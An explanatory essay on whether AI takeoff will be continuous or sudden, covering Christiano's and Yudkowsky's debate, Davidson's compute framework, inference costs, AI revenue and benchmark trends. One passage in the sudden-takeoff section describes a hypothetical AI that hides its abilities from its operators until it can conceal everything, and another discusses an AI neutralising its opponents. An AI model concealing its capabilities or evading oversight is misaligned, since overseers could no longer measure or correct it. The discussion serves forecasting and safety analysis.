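# Continuous and sudden AI takeoff, and how the cost of AI affects its spread

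## What takeoff, continuity and the price of AI mean

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with limited effects to AI powerful enough to transform the world. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "transform" only for a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Researchers disagree about how takeoff would happen. Some expect a long series of systems, each a little better than the last, while others expect one system to leap far ahead of everything before it. They also disagree about whether the first AI able to do a given kind of work will be expensive to run, and whether a high price would slow its spread while governments and safety researchers prepare.

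CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses "timelines" for the time until advanced AI arrives and "takeoff" for what happens afterwards. There is less agreement on exactly when takeoff starts and ends. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the classic definition as the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) to superintelligence, and adds that both terms are hard to define. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100 per cent, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical work of fixing it.

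### Smoothness, length and date

In a continuous takeoff, each AI system is only somewhat better than the one before, so systems nearly as powerful are already in use when a new one arrives. In a sudden, or discontinuous, takeoff, capability or its effects jump far beyond those of earlier systems. Takeoff speed, which is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time, is a separate property. Four hypothetical futures show that these properties can combine freely. In each, AI can do a fifth of the world's mental work at the start and all of it by the end.

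- The climb begins in 2030 and takes twenty-five years, at about three percentage points a year.
- The climb begins in 2030 and takes ten months. A new model appears every fortnight, and each can do about four points more of the work than its predecessor.
- In 2030 a laboratory trains a single model that can do everything. Nothing between a fifth and the whole ever exists.
- AI stays at a fifth until 2060, when a new method lifts it to three fifths within a month. It stays there until 2075, when another discovery supplies the rest.

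The ten-month climb is continuous and very fast. People work with a nearly as powerful system before each new one arrives, but only for two weeks. In the scenario with jumps in 2060 and 2075, the jumps are sudden and late, and the takeoff as a whole is long. People have decades to prepare, but before each jump they have no system resembling the next one.

In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander compares a fast continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

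A takeoff without jumps can still be fast if the distance is short or the pace is high. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) measures both in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in a training run, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20 per cent of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year over that period, and could grow a hundredfold. Covering the distance would take a little under six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher. The distance might also be much shorter than he guessed. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which he reckoned corresponds to about ten times the training compute, or six months of growth at the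 higher rate. Even assuming no discontinuity, Davidson gave a takeoff of less than a year a probability of about 15 per cent, and one of less than five years about 60 per cent, though he calls these probabilities "not robust".

Part of that high pace comes from the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The loop can strengthen continuously, with weak systems helping a little and stronger ones helping more.

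It also explains why "slow takeoff" is a misleading term. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used "fast" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow" for a continuous, widespread acceleration. His test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. "Slow" describes the shape of the curve, but many readers take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained about this in *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* (2024) and argued, though only as a weak expectation, that a smooth takeoff should come sooner. AI contributes to AI research earlier in a smooth takeoff than in a sudden one, where it contributes little until near the end. Suppose the remaining research would take ten years without useful AI assistants. If middling assistants double the pace after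 year four, the remaining six years of work take three, and the total is seven years.

A "slow" takeoff can also be quick once it starts. In the view that the people Cotra describes call slow, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. One commenter on Raemon's post noted that some people use "slow" to mean more than ten years and others to mean more than six months. The commenter preferred to name a start point, an end point and a duration, which would have prevented a good deal of confusion.

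### What AI can do and what it changes

Capability takeoff is growth in what AI can do, while impact takeoff is growth in its effects on the world. Researchers often track capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. They usually measure impact by economic output, although Cotra prefers progress in physical technology such as batteries and spacecraft.

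Davidson's report shows how impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy, and if those barriers gave way over decades, a fast capability takeoff would produce a slow impact takeoff. Physical limits could also slow the impact. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house. But barriers might also hold AI's effects near zero until a system is powerful enough to overcome them, and the effects would then come all at once. An AI company could cause a milder jump by keeping its best models for its own research and releasing them late.

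Davidson weakly expects the impact of AI that stays under human control to lag behind its capabilities. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to being able to do all of them, and that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent. New technologies have typically taken decades to show up in growth figures, and workers whose jobs are at stake will resist.

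A surprising amount of disagreement about AI is about how long after AGI arrives the physical world will change. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe have come to expect AGI soon, but expect it to change the physical world late, if at all. Two people can both predict AGI in 2028 while one expects an upheaval and the other expects the economy to keep growing at 2 per cent.

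An AI's impact depends on how many copies of it can run, as well as on what it can do. Davidson imagines an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough computing power to run one copy. Almost nobody would lose a job to it. Working out how many copies the world can run, and at what price, requires distinguishing between building a model and using it.

### Training, inference and tokens

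Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well, which takes a developer's computers weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to do work. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train frontier models, the most capable at a given date, on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

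A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each often a word or part of one. It generates one token at a time, and each takes a similar amount of calculation. In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson estimates how many tokens the computers that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could generate. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If it lasted four months, the computers performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Generating one token takes about 10¹² operations, so the same computers could produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 simultaneous tasks at ten tokens a second each. If a later model could do AI research as well as OpenAI's staff, the computers that had trained it could immediately supply a research workforce many thousands of times larger than the human one.

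That calculation assumes the model needs few tokens for each piece of work. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, developers have also improved results by having models reason at length before answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and checks them, which adds tokens and therefore cost. At Davidson's three million tokens a second, the machines complete 3,000 tasks a second if each task takes 1,000 tokens, but only about 30 if the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens.

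The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb for what the extra reasoning buys, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. By this rule, a hundred times more inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more pre-training. The developer pays for extra pre-training once and spreads the cost over every later use, while extra inference adds a cost to every task that uses it. But users can choose which tasks get it, and might pay a thousand times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount for an easy question.

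However, extra inference necessarily makes each request more expensive only when it happens at deployment, as the model serves the request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, distinguishes this from extra inference during training, when a developer has a model work at length on problems and then trains models on the results. If that training works well enough, the next model may give a comparable answer without the long reasoning, and its users avoid most of the cost.

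### Three prices

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and claims that it is getting more expensive are often both true, because they refer to different prices. The price per token is what a provider charges for a fixed quantity of text, usually a million tokens. The price of the newest model is the cost of doing a task with the best model available at the time. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price for a given level of performance on a given date.

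Suppose a law firm uses AI to check long contracts. In the first year, the newest model finds 70 per cent of the faults. In the second year, a new model reasons for much longer and finds 95 per cent, while a rival company releases a small model that matches the first model's 70 per cent using a million tokens at $1 per million. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model, price per million tokens | $10 | $8 |
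| Newest model, tokens per contract | 1 million | 20 million |
| Newest model, price per contract | $10 | $160 |
| Lowest price per contract for finding 70% of faults | $10 | $1 |

The price per token on the newest model has fallen by a fifth, while the price of having the newest model check a contract has risen sixteenfold and the fixed-capability price has fallen to a tenth. Real prices have diverged similarly. Ord noted in early 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference, at a time when the cost of training a model of GPT-4's standard was falling about fourfold a year. The training figure is related to the fixed-capability price but does not measure it. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition from open-weight models all push down the price of an existing capability. The trained parameters of open-weight models are published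 so that anyone with the hardware can run them, but someone who downloads a model that needs twenty million tokens per contract still has to pay for the computing.

The launch cost of a capability is what a task costs on the first system able to do it. For finding 95 per cent of the faults, it is $160. Dividing the cost of an AI doing a task by the cost of a person doing it gives the cost ratio. If a paralegal of equal skill costs $80 per contract, the cost ratio at launch is 2, and most firms will keep the paralegal. They will not keep the paralegal at that price for long if the fixed-capability price goes on falling. The time between the first system with a capability and the date when that capability is cheap enough for wide use is the expensive period. Taking "cheap enough" to mean level with human cost, and assuming a steady rate of decline, its length is

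years = log(cost ratio at launch) ÷ log(factor by which the price falls each year)

With a ratio of 2 and a tenfold annual fall in price, the expensive period lasts under four months. If the launch cost is fifty times higher, for a ratio of 100, it still lasts only two years. With the same ratio of 100 but a threefold annual fall, it lasts a little over four years. A higher first price lengthens the period and a faster fall shortens it, but because the length depends on the logarithm of the ratio, even an enormous first price adds less time than one might expect. The formula is a starting point, since wide use may need a price well below human wages, and firms take time to reorganise even when the price is right.

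Davidson's report largely set running costs aside. He estimated that in 2023 one could rent computing power equal to a standard estimate of the human brain's for about $10 an hour, and inferred that AI would cost less than human labour as soon as it could do the same work. A footnote allowed that the first AI to perform a valuable task might instead be very expensive to run, with the price falling afterwards. Ord takes this further, suggesting that if long reasoning drives progress, the first human-level systems might cost more than the equivalent human labour. Researchers could then study them, and show them to world leaders, before they transformed society. Whether the first such systems will be this expensive, and whether that would delay their spread long enough to matter, are empirical questions.

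## The case for continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Its core argument has three steps.

1. Before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would speed up the economy, or strengthen an army, almost as much.
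3. So AI will already be transforming the world when the extremely intelligent system arrives.

Both sides expect AI to become immensely powerful eventually, but they disagree about how much the weaker systems that come first will matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, rejects the second step of the essay's argument in his and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*. He argues that an AI built with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas might have almost none of the effect of one built with all of them.

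### Why weaker systems would come first

Christiano supports the first step partly with ordinary experience. A crude version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and he considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

Christiano also argues from investment. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier a rival could have raised $5 billion to train one that would merely transform it, and earned six months of enormous profits. Another company could have entered the market even earlier with a still weaker system. Christiano expects people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily, so many companies should be looking for these openings, and someone should build each intermediate system about as soon as it is profitable. This argument assumes that half the money buys something useful, which may not be true if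 an ability appears only above some threshold.

Christiano considers the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view, since a modest change in brains produced a species that took over the planet. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or making technology, so a few simple changes could suddenly improve those abilities a great deal. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make their product far better, they will probably find it early.

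He applies the same reasoning to universality, the point at which a system can go on learning without limit. If universality is valuable, developers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it, so it will first appear in systems that are slow, expensive and still fairly weak. On this reasoning, new capabilities are expensive at first in a continuous takeoff, because competitors release them before making them cheap.

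According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in a gradual takeoff researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and governments have time to get involved, but many companies and states compete and none of them controls the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods have to be ready before anyone has a comparable system to test them on.

### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

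The research group AI Impacts studied how often a technology leaps ahead with no slightly worse version before it. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

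Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts treats this as roughly an upper bound, because it deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure. It counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and if a third of those met AI Impacts' strictest standard, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. At a rate between 8 and 32 per cent, a new technology is more likely to progress continuously than to make a large jump, but such a jump in AI would not be extraordinary.

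The individual cases are mixed too. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased message speed by as much as roughly 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs, which are more similar to modern AI, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the neural network boom, wasn't a jump of that size either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

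Nuclear weapons suggest that a technology's best performance at any price can jump while its performance per dollar barely changes. They delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. They did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar, though the evidence for this is rather weak.

### World output as a test

Christiano's test is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Output now grows a little under 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The table gives annual growth rates for three invented futures.

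| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Rise in output over years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration | 3% | 6% | 12% | 24% | 48% | 100% | 2.2-fold |
| Late acceleration | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 30% | 100% | 1.5-fold |
| Leap | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 1.1-fold |

Only the steady acceleration passes. The late acceleration fails, even though everyone would notice its economy growing ten times faster than normal in year 5. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30 per cent when he wrote the essay and later raised it to between 40 and 50 per cent, but he put almost all of that on futures close to the boundary, like the late acceleration. He gave less than 10 per cent to something like the leap.

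AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history. Whenever world output had doubled in some number of years, the group checked whether it had already doubled in no more than four times as many. The Industrial Revolution passes. There are two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
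- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000.

The older of the two exceptions coincides with the beginning of agriculture, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong support for Christiano from twelve thousand years of history. Researchers usually compare an AI takeoff with the transformations brought by farming and industry, and farming seems to have failed the test. However, the data are poor, and the group had to extrapolate for this exception from an estimate that output grew by $0.6 billion over 15,000 years, when a doubling needed $1.8 billion. At that pace a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, but nobody really knows what the world produced in 10,000 BC.

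### Could output rise too late to be useful?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of that historical check, focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. Capable AI could bring about both that point and faster growth, but after different delays. Faster growth requires businesses everywhere to adopt the technology, while an AI working against its makers only has to neutralise its opponents, which might take much less time. People could therefore lose control while the growth figures still look normal.

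Kokotajlo's precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He accepts that with AI the growth could come first, but claims that output and control are only loosely linked.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects output to accelerate first, because AI products should have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could therefore put a system to work and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Christiano made a similar argument in the 2018 essay, saying that AI at the time was slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and the systems in between will fall between the two. Kokotajlo found some of this helpful but did not change his mind.

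I think the objection weakens the test more than it weakens the case for continuous takeoff. AI could improve in small steps throughout Kokotajlo's scenario, so people tracking its capabilities would have warning of the takeoff, even though economic growth figures would reveal it too late.

AI could also develop gradually but affect output only late. One critic suggested that the part of the economy driven by AI might grow steadily for years while remaining too small to notice, then quickly overtake the rest. Christiano replied by supposing that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total goes from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, which took the total from about 1 to 2. This four-year doubling came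 before the one-year doubling, so the scenario narrowly passes the test.

AI output can roughly triple each year, at most, if total output is to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If human output is 1 and AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2, which raises the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, total output rises by only about two thirds, even with normal growth in human output included.

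Bottlenecks complicate the calculation, because AI may do some kinds of work long before others. Suppose one AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and the other half keeps its price. A basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55. If another AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50. Measured output would be almost the same with either AI, and might then surge when a later system made the other half cheaper too.

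Christiano argues instead that bottlenecks spread the transition out. While AI still needs people for some tasks, the two together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI raises output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that one such effect, in which AI handles short tasks and people handle long ones, would be enough to guarantee a slow takeoff. The critic thought these effects too small to matter. Christiano also conceded that some reasonable measures of output will probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how they value AI research. If he is right, the four-year test can't settle the argument by itself.

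### Revenue before explosive growth

Christiano later proposed looking at how much general AI systems earn before growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, their revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the fast view, it should be smaller, and he suggested a range from $10 million to $10 trillion, or six factors of ten. If someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks it is equally likely to happen in each factor of ten, then each one that revenue passes through without a takeoff rules out a sixth of their original probability.

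He guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, which would cover two of the six factors of ten, and thought it was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. Revenue of $100 billion would cover four of the six. On the fast view, the chance of getting that far would have been only one in three, so the evidence would favour the slow view by 3 to 1. Someone who started with a one-third probability of a fast takeoff would lower it to one in seven.

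Revenue has now passed that mark. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market, about a thousandth of the world economy.

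Later figures are higher. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales about a month of sales up to a full year, reached about $81 billion at the end of October. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. For OpenAI, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion, or $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Christiano had warned that revenue is sensitive to unimportant accounting questions like this one. But the difference between a combined $131 billion and a combined $151 billion is negligible on a scale of six factors of ten.

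A more serious problem is that the fast view may never have implied that range. One sceptic told Christiano that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about the earnings of AI short of AGI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so anyone could have foreseen at least $1 billion of AI revenue. Christiano answered that a fast takeoff requires earlier systems not to transform the world, so anyone who predicts one must expect the impact of those systems to stop somewhere, and should say where. Both have a point. Revenue of $100 billion rules out the idea that AI stays a curiosity until the end, but many people who expect a sudden takeoff never believed that. The two views make clearly different predictions only about revenue in the trillions.

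The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. In Christiano's simple model, takeoff is fast if AI output keeps growing faster than threefold a year until it rivals human output. The revenue figures therefore support his claim that weaker AI is valuable, but they also make the four-year doubling in his original test less likely.

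That would change if growth slowed, and it may be slowing already. You and Bye note that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took around four months to double again. They suggest that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of adoption, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. Whether revenue keeps tripling depends on how many more such advances there are. If revenue does keep tripling, AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they call this extrapolation very naive.

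### Smooth and abrupt records of capability

Revenue reflects sales and adoption as well as ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability more directly because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which beat the previous record by five points and was above the earlier trend (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026).

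Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years, or 140 points, that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. That standard is too coarse for a field that moves this fast, because it would exclude even three years of progress arriving in one model, which would be an enormous shock. A better sign of continuity is that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within about a week, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about competitors.

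FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives a very different impression. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Steady improvement can produce both records. A common way to model test scores is

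score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability is far below the difficulty of the problems, the score stays near zero, and when it is far above, the score stays near 100 per cent. In between, the score climbs steeply. Suppose ability rose at a constant rate between the two dates, and ignore the revision of the problems. The model then gives these scores:

| Months after July 2025 | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
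|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 97.6% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the model gains two thirds of the whole score in the middle seven months. The problems in Tier 4 are all very hard, so a steadily improving model goes from failing most of them to solving most of them in a short time. The index combines easier and harder benchmarks, so when models max out one, their scores on others can still rise.

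The index is smooth partly because it combines many tests, which hides jumps in particular skills. Its points also have no fixed relation to effects in the world. For someone who needs one particular skill, the abrupt record may be more relevant. A mathematician who wanted help with problems of Tier 4 difficulty would have found AI almost useless in July 2025, but could have handed it nearly all of them fourteen months later.

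## The case for sudden takeoff

People who expect a sudden takeoff usually accept that some measure of AI will rise smoothly throughout. They argue that a smooth rise in ability can still change the world abruptly, and that AI will eventually improve itself faster than people can respond.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a transformation over decades, with each invention making others possible, as the steam engine led to the railway. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-like AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks much less likely.

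The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the mechanism in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement also increases optimisation power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, measured from human-level AI, which is a later starting point than Davidson's.

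### Smooth curves with sudden effects

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky granted that breakthroughs have precursors. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had a reactor that almost worked. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these did not fly at a slightly lower speed. Yudkowsky argued in the exchange that people can always look back and find something that rose steadily, but the world changes only when a system becomes good enough to use. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did it well enough to start replacing other methods.

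Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that starts at 0.1 on a scale where an average person scores 100, and whose ability triples every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 24 | 73 | 219 |

Between years 3 and 4 the AI goes from very weak to slightly less weak, and perhaps a minor journal publishes a paper about it. Between years 6 and 7 it goes from well below an average person to far above one, and all of society changes. People can measure its ability only vaguely at the time, but years later somebody works out the right scale and discovers that the growth rate never changed.

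The example depends heavily on assuming that AI has almost no effect below human level. If an AI scoring 73 had a third of the effect of one scoring 219, year 6 would already be an upheaval. Monthly tests would also show that the last year was a continuous takeoff, although a very fast one. Tripling in a year means growing by about 10 per cent a month, so the scores would begin 73, 80, 88, 96, 105.

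But monthly tests only help if people know which score matters. Astral Codex Ten quotes a comment on the debate from the writer Gwern, who pointed out that language models had steadily improved at predicting text, but nobody could say which skills would appear at which level of accuracy. Yudkowsky agreed. He thought people could predict the important thresholds from smooth trends if they had already watched the same process on a few other planets.

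Other thresholds come from an AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky argues that regulation and bureaucracy block most of the benefit of moderately clever AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if getting permission to sell it takes years. An AI clever enough to get around the barriers would not have to wait. He therefore expects the world economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI kills everyone.

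An AI might also have reasons to hide its abilities. It would do nothing suspicious while it could conceal only 95 per cent of its activity from its operators, because it would expect them to catch it, but it could act once it could conceal everything. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose score doubles every six months, stands at 200 and would have to reach 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. It would need to pretend to be harmless for only a year, during which its apparent progress would slow down. This argument is hard to test because it is consistent with almost any smooth graph, but it gives a reason to distrust measurements that depend on the AI's cooperation.

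### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should be willing to say where else such jumps will occur. He argued that if an AI can go from useless to world-changing in one step, some products should go from earning nothing to earning $100 billion a year in one step. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and general sluggishness would prevent that, even if the technology allowed it. Christiano considered this the main thing he had learned from the conversation, and Yudkowsky's reply left them with few predictions to disagree about.

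They did discuss Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach somewhat under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings would bring that to less than $320 million by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn hundreds of times as much, and You and Bye suggest that coding agents set off this year's burst of growth. Coding AI therefore became valuable much faster than Christiano guessed, though it was somewhat useful for several years first, as he expected.

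Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which broke the earlier trend in performance. Christiano thought the jump happened because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers, and that even then it equalled only a few years of progress. He expected hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars to go into AI before it became transformative, which would leave few such neglected areas. Yudkowsky disagreed, because investment in a field does not reach every problem within it. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no comparable team was trying to build a similar Go program.

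So far, investment seems to have left little room for one developer to pull far ahead, at least among language models, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's latest capability record so quickly. But rivals who all follow the same approach could miss a different and better one, and whoever found it could then make a sudden jump.

Christiano also argued against sudden self-improvement. If an AI could go from modest ability to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could probably have done it in a month, and would have got there first. Similarly, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. AI would then take roughly a year to double in usefulness, and later doublings might take six months and then three.

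He conceded one important exception, that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then changed their minds. A company that kept its models from its own researchers for a long time could create the same kind of gap, although a delay of a few weeks would create only a small one.

Neither man won the debate outright, but it persuaded some forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The site's forecasters had given about a 70 per cent probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first, and they lowered it by about 4 per cent after the debate.

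### How AI research could feed on itself

The strength of the research feedback loop depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI does its share almost instantly and people's remaining work takes as long as before, the gain is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work AI does)

If AI does half the work of research, the pace doubles. If it does 90 per cent, the pace rises tenfold, and at 99 per cent a hundredfold. Christiano is right that partial automation should come before full automation. Astral Codex Ten supports him with the example of laboratories where interns do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. But the formula also supports Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff, because the pace rises most steeply when little human work remains. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the pace by ten, as does going from nothing to 90.

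In practice, construction, experiments and computing power would also limit the pace. Yudkowsky once imagined engineers who think a million times faster than people. They could do eighteen months of thinking in 47 seconds, so he saw no reason why they should still need eighteen months to develop a new generation of computer chips. They would need more than 47 seconds, though, because they would have to build factories and wait for experiments. Software research needs no new factories, but it does need computing power to test ideas.

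A faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, Elon Musk replaces his brain with a computer of equal ability and spends a year finding a way to raise his IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the balance between these effects as a single number. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice the efficiency means twice the research per month. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI researchers are now twice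 as productive. So

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the greater difficulty and the greater productivity cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In each case in this table, the first doubling takes three months, and all times are in months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for ten doublings |
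|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 3,069 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. When r is 2, they take ten months in total, and the tenth takes four days. The process is still continuous, since efficiency passes through every value on the way up. People would have a slightly weaker system to study before each stronger one, but by the end they would have only days to study it.

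Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. At 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first three take only eleven months in total. If software had previously doubled once a year, that would be three years of progress in less than one. When r is above 1, the formula must eventually fail, because software cannot become infinitely efficient.

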